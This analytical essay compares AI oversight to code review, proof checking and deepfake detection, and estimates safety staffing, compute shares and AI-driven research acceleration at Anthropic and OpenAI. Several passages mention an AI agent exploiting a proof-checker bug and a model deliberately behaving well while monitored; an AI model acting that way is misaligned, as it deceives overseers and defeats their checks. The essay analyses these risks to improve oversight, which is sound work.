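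Lean has a small trusted program, called the kernel, which checks that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. It makes no difference who wrote the proof, how they found it or whether they are honest. An AI system can therefore search for proofs by any method, and people need to trust only the checker. In code review, by contrast, people often rely on what they know about the author, and a plausible but faulty change may get through.

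But an error in the kernel could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at looking for them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one try this without being asked to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, and a public collection now has 36. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The Lean community used it on the Riemann proof within months of Breitner's first experiments.

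The one-day check therefore drew on a lot of earlier work, including Mathlib, a shared library of 2.5 million lines with more than 700 contributors. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined carefully.

### The statement that people still have to read

A computer can check that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement means what people intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

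The Riemann hypothesis takes only a couple of lines to state in Lean once Mathlib's definitions are in place. Alpöge also proved a version for a wider family of functions, which needed new statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that in two of these, a strict inequality excludes genuine exceptions, so writing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" would have made the statement false.

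Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom Math has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. OpenAI published 290 AI-generated results with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

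The proof of the classification is good evidence that its definitions are right, because a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. Safety requirements don't have this protection. Defining "harmful output" too narrowly makes it easier to prove that a system never produces any, so a successful proof may be a sign of a weak definition.

A proof also covers only what its authors have modelled. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz testing a verified data-compression program. The tests found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the unverified software on which the program ran. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing what to model. They work for a company that does this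 work commercially, but the evidence from mathematics supports their argument.

### Detecting synthetic media

Fake images, audio and video are much harder to detect by proof. No property of a photograph's pixels defines it as genuine, so detectors learn to recognise the traces that earlier image generators left, and those traces change with each new generator.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested leading open-source deepfake detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated on social media or been submitted to a detection service. The detectors' scores on a standard measure of accuracy were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older academic test sets. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts, who are too few to examine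 everything people post.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose one image in 100 is fake and a detector classifies 90% of both fake and genuine images correctly. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 90 of the 100 fakes along with 990 genuine ones. Only one flag in 12 is right, and someone has to check all 1,080 flagged images to find the fakes.

Instead of judging whether a photograph is genuine, people can check where the file came from. A camera can attach a digital signature to each photograph, and anyone can then quickly check whether the signature is valid. This check gives an exact answer about the file's origin, but a valid signature doesn't rule out a staged scene, and an unsigned photograph may be genuine.

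### Which fields resemble AI oversight

| Field | Output | Checking capacity | Backlog | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review at one company | Pull requests up 3.1-fold | Reviewers up 1.5-fold; automated review of about 84% | Hard to see, because reviews became thinner | Reverts flat; hidden defects unmeasured |
| Software flaws | About 100,000 in 2026, double the 2025 total | Fast at Microsoft, slow in many other places | 4,866 reported in one ledger, beside 217 marked fixed | About 1.4% exploited |
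| Memory safety of libraries | Proofs for 123 libraries | Automatic | None once a proof is complete | Faults outside the stated property |
| Machine-checked mathematics | Proofs of up to 17 million lines | Dozens of checkers, the fastest taking minutes | Statements that nobody has read carefully | About 38 of 290 formalisations lacked the main theorem |
| Synthetic media | No reliable count | Weak detectors and a few analysts | Unknown | Detector scores down 45–50% on real-world material |

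Checking kept up best in the two fields that had an exact statement to check and a checker whose result doesn't depend on trusting the author. Output in those fields could grow a hundredfold with little extra human work. People who had to judge whether something was good enough either fell behind or examined each item less closely.

Monitoring AI agents most resembles code review. The volume is large, most items are harmless, nobody has an exact definition of a bad one, and another AI system does much of the reading. If the comparison holds, a developer under pressure will probably keep its coverage high while checking less thoroughly, and outsiders who see only the coverage won't notice. Regularly testing the monitors with planted violations would reveal the decline, because the monitors would catch a smaller share of them.

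Dangerous behaviour in a model is more like a software flaw, because a reported case is often easy to confirm but slow to repair. Training a model to avoid one dangerous behaviour may leave similar ones untouched, so testers have to check the repair as well. AI developers have an advantage over most software companies when a model runs on their own servers, since a single repair reaches every user at once. They lose this advantage if they release the model for download, because people can keep using the old copy indefinitely.

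Testing a model for deception is similar to detecting synthetic media. In both cases, the tester learns from past examples, but the next model may behave differently, so high scores on an old test set can create false confidence. Investigators can sometimes confirm that media is fake by finding the original, but testers have no original against which to check a model's intentions.

Of the three fields, mathematics is the least like AI oversight as a whole, but some of its methods could apply to the software around a model. "No program in this container can open a network connection" is a precise claim about ordinary code, and it is closer to what the seL4 team proved than a claim that a model "does not mislead its users" would be. Such proofs might also have to cover the hardware and the runtime, and they would not establish what a model does with the access it is given. They could still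 reduce the number of actions that people and monitors need to judge.

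## How people, money and computing power are divided

The earlier calculations used 50 builders for each checker only as an example, because there is no reliable count of capability workers. Safety staff are easier to count, since many work at small organisations that list their teams online. Even so, two recent counts of OpenAI's safety staff differ by a factor of eight.

### How many people work on safety

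In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. For the new count, he listed the organisations he could find and looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn staff and publications. He calls the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess".

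Part of the increase comes from better counting. Organisations founded after 2022 account for 243 of the 604 technical staff in his data. The older organisations, including three that have since stopped technical work, total 386 by his current figures, compared with the 300 he counted in 2022. Some of the extra 86 are recent hires and some are people he had missed. If the older organisations haven't shrunk overall, recounting explains at most 28% of the rise. Their non-technical total went from 100 in the earlier count to 294, so recounting could explain up to half of the rise in non-technical staff.

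The new count may still be too low. One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions always go up, with his figure for 2016 rising from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. The reader suggested that if the pattern continues, the true number today is 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that part of the pattern comes from a change of method. The new count assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded, so it shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the figures for early years but not the latest one. But he accepts that he may have missed people at the large developers, and another reader put DeepMind's current safety team at more than 40.

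Only 100 of the 604 work at organisations that McAleese classes as evaluators: 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. Most of the others do research, such as studying how models work internally. Much of that research may eventually improve verification, but the number of people outside the developers who could test a new model this month is probably closer to 100 than to 600.

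### Safety staff at the large developers

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate of how the leading companies divide their staff. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among the more than 11,000 employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

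McAleese had listed 15 technical safety researchers and ten governance staff at OpenAI about six months earlier. Hiring since then is unlikely to explain the eightfold difference from Olson's figure. McAleese counted only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and partly inferred their size from what they published. Olson's broader category may include staff who deal with misuse or protect users, and they would seldom appear on research papers.

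The ratio also depends on who is counted in the denominator. The 11,000 include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and none of the four companies' totals shows how many people do capability research. As an illustration, suppose that one employee in three does capability research.

| Safety staff | Other staff per safety worker | Capability staff per safety worker, if a third of all staff do capability work |
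|---|---|---|
| 373 (Olson) | 28 | 10 |
| 85 technical researchers (McAleese) | 128 | 43 |

The ratio for the same companies therefore ranges from 10:1 to 128:1. There is no firm source for the common claims that capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by 50:1 or 100:1.

Published research is no better as a measure of effort. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. The share classified as safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. But Finke had left out a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. Another reader raised the more basic problem that companies rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable, so a company that published one safety paper and nothing else would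 score 100%, however much capability work it kept secret.

### What the money totals include

The claim that the world spends 10,000 times as much on AI development as on safety has no firm source either. A ratio that high requires comparing a very broad total with a very narrow one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that capital spending on AI will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. At 10,000 to 1, safety would receive $100 million a year. But much of the trillion pays for chips that are used to serve customers or run social media feeds, or that belong to companies that don't build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

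The $100 million also looks too low. If a technical safety researcher costs $400,000 a year including overheads, the 604 that McAleese counted cost about $240 million a year, excluding computing power. Philanthropists pay for part of this. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna have directed roughly $336 million to AI safety over the years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn does most of his giving, distributed about $34 million in 2025. These grants pay some of the same salaries, so adding them to the $240 million would count some money twice.

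Outside evaluators are far smaller than the companies they test. At the same assumed cost per person, METR's 31 staff would cost about $12 million a year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or $12 million about every seven hours.

The companies spend more, but how much is harder to establish. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* estimates that Anthropic spends $400 million to $700 million a year on safety, or 5% to 8% of its costs, and that its competitors spend 1% to 3%. The estimate includes Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. That work also makes Claude a better product, so a stricter count might leave some of it out. McAleese lists 40 safety researchers at Anthropic. If both numbers are right, Anthropic spends at least $10 million per researcher, so either most of the money goes on computing power or the two sources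 define safety work very differently.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power during one week of that quarter. If half of the $10 billion went to research and that week was typical, safety's share was about $300 million for the quarter. That is more than all the technical safety researchers in McAleese's count are paid in a year.

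| Total | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety payroll, 2025 | About $240 million | 604 people at an assumed $400,000 each; no computing power |
| Anthropic's safety spending, as *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* estimates it | $400–700 million a year | Constitutional AI, interpretability and evaluations |
| Anthropic's computing power for safety research | About $1.2 billion a year | 6% of research computing power, if research takes half the total; no salaries |
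| OpenAI's cloud computing, 2025 | $16 billion | Research, training and serving customers |
| OpenAI's planned computing, 2026 | $50 billion | The same |
| AI capital spending, 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion | Chips and data centres for every kind of AI |

These totals support any ratio of development to safety spending from about 16 to 1, counting only Anthropic's research computing, to several thousand to 1. The lower end is more informative about verification because it compares two uses of the same resource, and one company could shift that resource between them.

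### Computing power and the 6%

Anthropic released its estimate in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, which is one reason to measure it. Chips use electricity and produce logs, so their use leaves more of a record than an engineer's attention does.

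Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Safety's share of the company's total computing power would be smaller. Gan assumed that a developer at full speed uses 5% of all its computing power for safety research and 50% for capability research, so safety's share of research computing power is about 9%. Anthropic's estimated share was about a third lower. Gan's results might be worse if they started from Anthropic's share, but they might also be better, because a developer that does little safety research has more to gain from the first increase.

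Safety's share of computing power may vary from week to week, so one week's measurement may not be typical. Suppose safety research uses a steady 6 units and capability research 94. If a large training run doubles capability research to 188 units for a week, safety's share falls from 6% to about 3%, although nobody has cut any safety work. The share could rise well above its average in a week when the company tests a finished model. Repeated measurements over a year would be much more useful than one. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down, and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

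In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, over four years. People familiar with the team's requests said it never received that amount. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, joined Anthropic and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025).

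Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the computing power it set aside would have quickly become a smaller share of its total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power was equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. A fifth of the first amount is a little over 1% of the second. Unless OpenAI had already secured much more than it was using in 2023, the promised 20% would have fallen below Anthropic's 6%. A commitment to a share of whatever computing power the company has at the time would avoid this.

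OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This computing power is used to check what models do, whereas the 20% promised in 2023 was for research. For work that uses $10 billion of computing power, a 20% overhead would add $2 billion.

The share of computing power that goes to safety depends heavily on whether monitoring counts as safety work. Imagine a developer that uses 100 units of computing power for research, including six for safety research, and another 20 to monitor all of it. Safety research alone is 5% of the 120 units, but adding monitoring raises the share to 22%. Both figures are honest, so a regulator who set a minimum of 20% could find either that the developer had met it or that it had reached only a quarter of it.

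### Drawing the boundary

The dispute over what to count has mattered more in practice since people began proposing limits on capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies try to relabel their projects. The simplest definition counts everything an AI company does as capability work. Nobody could cheat, but a limit would then also restrict safety research and customers' use of models. Customers' use gives outsiders some power and knowledge of what the models can do. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some activities, including narrowly defined safety work, and count doubtful cases as capability work. They accept that this may misclassify a harmless project, because they think missing a project that speeds up AI would be worse.

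Dean and Larsen (2026) use a similarly strict rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They count any work that benefits capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Under this rule, CoBench, the internal test that Anthropic treats as safety evidence, might well count as capability work. If a third of the computing power in Anthropic's 6% went to projects that serve both purposes, a strict count would leave 4%.

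These definitions are designed to limit capability research, so they are a poor basis for judging how much safety work a company does. For example, training a model to report its own mistakes may contribute a lot to verification and also make the model more useful. The strict rule excludes that work from the safety total. A count meant to measure safety work would have to include it, perhaps in a separate category for work that serves both purposes.

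Dean and Larsen also set out how a company could support its numbers. It would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used, and how long it ran. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, for example every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capability work, and an outside auditor would check the result.

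The sample would catch large deceptions better than small ones because a project's chance of being picked in each draw is proportional to the computing power it uses. A disguised capability project that used 10% of the exempt computing power would have a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws, but one that used 1% would have only a 26% chance. The auditor would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capability work. A company could also move the work to chips outside the system.

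With extra safeguards, Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company is trying to mislead them. That may be accurate enough to confirm that a developer has cut capability research from two-thirds of its computing power to a fifth, but it would be far too coarse for tracking safety research. In their hypothetical example of a company that hasn't slowed down, research without capability benefits gets 4% of all computing power. If the 6% is also a share of the total, the error could be larger than that entire 4%.

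### Whether the gap is widening

Growth rates can be informative even when the levels are uncertain, provided that each source counts the same things every year.

| Resource | Growth |
|---|---|
| Technical safety staff, whole field | 21% a year |
| Capability researchers | Perhaps 30–40% a year |
| Anthropic's total staff, late 2023 to February 2026 | More than doubled each year |
| OpenAI's spending on computing power | About threefold each year |
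| Anthropic's spending on computing power | About fourfold each year |

If capability researchers increase by 35% a year and safety researchers by 21%, the number of capability researchers per safety researcher doubles in a little over six years, which is slow compared with the release of new models. The safety rate comes from the curve that McAleese fitted to his data, and the capability rate comes from a reader of his analysis who looked at a chart of the capability field. The doubling time is uncertain because McAleese used old organisations' present staff numbers for earlier years, which makes growth look slower than it was.

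Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown much faster. Anthropic had about 300 employees late in 2023, according to The Information, and roughly 2,000 by February 2026 (Olson 2026, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*). These totals include everyone from researchers to sales staff. Anthropic's safety teams may have grown just as quickly, but the teams of outside evaluators probably haven't. The staffing gap between developers and outside evaluators may therefore be widening faster than the gap between capability and safety work across the field.

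Computing power has grown even faster. If Anthropic keeps safety research at 6% of its spending on computing power, and that spending quadruples in a year, the computing budget for safety research also quadruples. If the safety staff grew by 21% over the same year, the budget per person would be 3.3 times as large. Some of that money would pay for larger experiments, and some for AI systems that do part of the work. The scarce resource would then be people, which the steady 6% share would not show.

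### Nuclear plants, medicines and aircraft

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) bases the 25% target on nuclear plants, where 20% to 30% of the capital cost often goes on safety. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The threshold of 205 comes from a rough calculation that assumes the danger doubles every five points, so a rise of 36 points would multiply it by about 150. By ptd's reckoning, the costliest AI attack so far was the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. An attack 150 times as costly would roughly match Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, which cost about $700 billion.

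ptd admits that the assumption about doubling is inaccurate. The Binance theft is also a weak starting point, since it doesn't show how much damage the model itself made possible. But the proposal has the advantage of naming in advance both a share and the capability score at which it would apply, so that people could tell whether a company had kept to it.

The comparison with nuclear power holds only partly. Much of a plant's safety spending buys concrete, backup pumps and emergency generators, which prevent or contain an accident. Equivalent spending in AI would cover safeguards, secure computers and monitoring as well as tests. If a developer's 25% had to cover all of that, monitoring overhead like OpenAI's might use up most of it, leaving little for testing whether the model deceives people.

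Trials in human volunteers commonly account for more than half of the direct cost of developing a new drug. They test whether the drug works as well as whether it is safe, so only part of that cost is comparable to safety verification in AI. The developer pays for the trials but can't sell the drug until a regulator accepts the results. It therefore can't cut spending on trials and release the drug anyway, as an AI developer often can with tests. The molecule also stays the same after approval, whereas an AI developer may replace its model within weeks, and people keep finding new uses for the old one.

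Aircraft certification is a better guide to how AI safety checking is staffed than to what it costs. In the United States, the regulator authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, so the number of government inspectors is a poor measure of how much checking takes place. Similarly, AI developers run most of the tests on their own models. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of this arrangement, since it was certified this way and two of the aircraft then crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Once a design has passed, the manufacturer can build hundreds of nearly identical aircraft and spread the cost of checking over many sales. AI developers can spread the cost in a similar way by copying a model, though each copy may do very different work.

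These industries have remained viable while devoting a large share of their resources to safety, but that doesn't establish that 25% of computing power, or any other share, would be enough for AI.

### From a small share to a failure

Whether safety can succeed with 3% or 6% of the resources depends on how much work it requires. Isaac Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone, as McAleese remarks in reply to a reader, while the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people. McAleese thinks fairer comparisons are the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000, though he got those figures from ChatGPT. On that view, a few thousand capable people could solve the technical problems of AI safety, and the field would need to grow severalfold, but not a hundredfold.

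Another reader replied that having too few people is much worse than having too many. That seems right when a failure could be irreversible. The comparisons also have a weakness, because the human genome didn't change while people were mapping it. Safety research may need more people each year just to keep testing the latest models.

Capability work can also help verification, and when capability teams are much larger than safety teams, even a small spillover matters a great deal. Suppose there are 1,000 capability engineers and 50 safety researchers. If 5% of the engineers' output is useful for verification, such as better tools for reading logs, it adds the equivalent of 50 people and doubles the safety effort. If 40% of the safety researchers' work also speeds up capability work, it adds the equivalent of 20 engineers, or 2%. But the engineers' remaining work creates new behaviour, and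 testing it could easily take more than the equivalent of 50 people.

Because the division is so uneven, giving safety more resources would also slow capability work only slightly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling computing power without hiring anyone raises progress by 37%. If safety research follows the same formula, a developer that raised safety's share of its research computing power from 6% to 12% would make 37% more progress on safety and about 3% less on capability.

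This is a good argument for moving computing power to safety at today's ratio, but it applies less as the shares become more equal. Moving computing power without hiring also has limits, since doubling progress on safety with the same staff would take about 4.7 times as much computing power for safety, or 28% of the developer's total. Nobody has measured whether safety research follows this formula. Some of it, such as interviewing staff about an incident, uses hardly any computing power, while large-scale monitoring uses a lot.

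Talent is harder to move. Fortune reports that demand for leading AI researchers far exceeds supply, and that Google DeepMind has used clauses barring some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months. After a year away from frontier models, a researcher's experience may be out of date. Anthropic's reputation for safety seems to have helped it attract engineers, but this helps verification only if they work on it, and some of them will end up making Claude more capable.

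Headcounts also don't account for differences in skill, which were large among the unassisted checkers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. The 373 safety researchers could do more than their number would suggest if safety teams attract unusually good people, but the real imbalance is worse than 28 to 1 if companies pay their best people to work on capability.

Staffing ratios also leave out the limits on access that outside evaluators describe. If a developer gives evaluators ten days of access and 20 people can already use all the capacity it allows, hiring another 20 halves the ratio of builders to checkers but adds no tests. If the developer instead gave them access a month earlier, while training was still under way, the original 20 would have four times as long to find problems.

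## Whether AI speeds up checking as much as building

As AI does more of the work, headcounts become a less accurate measure of the balance between building and checking. A company with 1,000 engineers and 50 checkers has 20 engineers per checker. If AI lets each engineer do ten times as much and each checker two and a half times as much, the company has the equivalent of 80 engineers per checker with the same staff. If the multipliers were swapped, it would have the equivalent of five engineers per checker.

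AI labour also costs money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If each of METR's 31 staff used as much on 250 working days a year, the annual bill would be about $19 million, compared with roughly $12 million for the staff themselves. Developers give METR free usage, but METR then depends for much of its labour on the companies it assesses.

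### How much faster Anthropic is building

The most detailed outside estimate of how much a developer's AI R&D has accelerated is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

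Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main published evidence is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the method, and other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

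METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

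Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capability and safety work, so METR couldn't confirm the company's 6% figure for safety research.

The access still revealed details missing from Anthropic's public risk report. That report, published in August, said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*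 (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If progress has doubled, AI has probably multiplied researchers' labour by much more than two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that multiplier at about ten. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

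1. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently developers use that power. AI assistance speeds up only the second. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three. Cotra puts the necessary speed-up in methods at 2.5 to 3, and widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
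2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate then takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Growth in staff and computing power used to make up for this, but the human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate from 4–9 to about 10, and calls it very uncertain.

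The second step squares any error in the first. With equal contributions from methods and computing power, METR's range of estimates implies very different uplifts, even before the third step:

| Overall speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up in methods | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | All developers' models included | 1.8 | 3.2 |
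| 1.8 | AI's 80% share of a doubling | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 2.0 | METR's overall judgement | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 2.9 | Highest alternative analysis | 4.8 | 23 |

Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff report from internal models. But that figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse.

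Thomas Kwa, who is also at METR, uses the amount of code people write to estimate the uplift (Kwa 2026). Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, the uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

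The result hardly changes if code is easier or harder to substitute for other work. If it is hard to substitute, extra code soon loses its value, so researchers would produce eight times as much only if coding had become about 23 times faster. They would then spend 17% of their time coding, and the hours saved would bring the uplift to 2.75. If code is easy to substitute, they would spend 83% of their time coding at nearly five times the old speed, and the uplift would be 2.9.

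The quality of the code makes more difference. Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps more with unimportant code, and to around 2 if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same function. Kwa settles on about 2.5 but warns that some colleagues disagree. If AI code were 1.5 times as long and half of it were barely useful, researchers would produce only 2.7 times as much useful code, and the uplift would be 1.6.

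The gap between 2.5 and 10 is partly due to timing, since Kwa's data end in June and Cotra's estimate is for the autumn. The rest is largely due to method. Applying Cotra's first two steps in reverse to an uplift of 2.5 gives an overall speed-up of about 1.3, at the low end of what METR considered unsurprising. Kwa applies Greenblatt's formula, in which labour counts slightly more than computing power, to research and development as a whole. With that method, an uplift of 2.5 gives a speed-up of about 1.7, and a doubling requires an uplift of only 3.5.

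Both mean a gain in speed, as if each researcher got several days' work done in one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold uplift as one where a company would be as well off if its technical staff lost AI but did four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing that much. By Cotra's estimate, Anthropic's researchers could do about 100 days' work in the ten business days METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

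### How much the checkers' load grows

A tenfold labour uplift for builders can increase checkers' work by much less than tenfold. Tests of dangerous abilities stop being useful as models improve, so if the uplift doubles the pace of capability progress, a test that would have lasted a year lasts about six months. Testers then have to build replacements twice as fast, which is much easier than building them ten times as fast.

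The load on code reviewers grows with the amount of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but someone or something still has to read the extra lines. The load on people who supervise agents depends on how much the agents do. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI now do three days' work for every day that human researchers do.

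Testers may struggle to achieve even a twofold speed-up if AI helps with only part of their work. Suppose a new test takes five months to build, including three months of timing human experts, arranging access and agreeing what may be published. If AI did everything else instantly, the test would still take three months, a speed-up of about 1.7. In Kwa's model, a checker who spends a fifth of the week coding, and the rest reading, interviewing and judging, gets an uplift of only 8^0.2, or about 1.5, from coding tools that give a capability researcher 2.8.

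AI helped with some parts of METR's own assessment more than others. METR used most of the free tokens it received from Anthropic for data analysis, which AI can speed up. It also had to interview people, reconcile conflicting explanations and work out how to describe evidence that Anthropic wouldn't let it publish. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress during the 11-week assessment as it once made in 22 weeks.

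### What OpenAI's agents can do unaided

OpenAI's November report gives more detail about particular tasks. The company estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

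This looks encouraging for safety because monitoring is a form of checking and writing code is a form of building, but monitoring a training run differs from safety monitoring. An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to notice when something stops working, and engineers usually find out soon afterwards whether it was right. A safety monitor may have to detect a model that deliberately behaves well while someone watches. Monitoring training runs also helps the builders directly, so a high success rate at it may speed up capability work more than verification.

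The rates also depend on which tasks people give to agents. If researchers handed over harder work as the agents improved, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress. The 46% would overstate how much of a researcher's job an agent could do if researchers kept the most delicate work for themselves.

The time an agent saves depends on how quickly a person can tell whether it succeeded. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and that the researcher checks every result, redoes failures from scratch, and loses no time while the agent runs.

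| Agent's success rate | Speed-up if checking takes 30 minutes | Speed-up if checking takes 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (all tasks, March) | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| 25% (serving code) | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| 46% (all tasks, October) | 1.42 | 0.96 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 2.65 | 1.41 |

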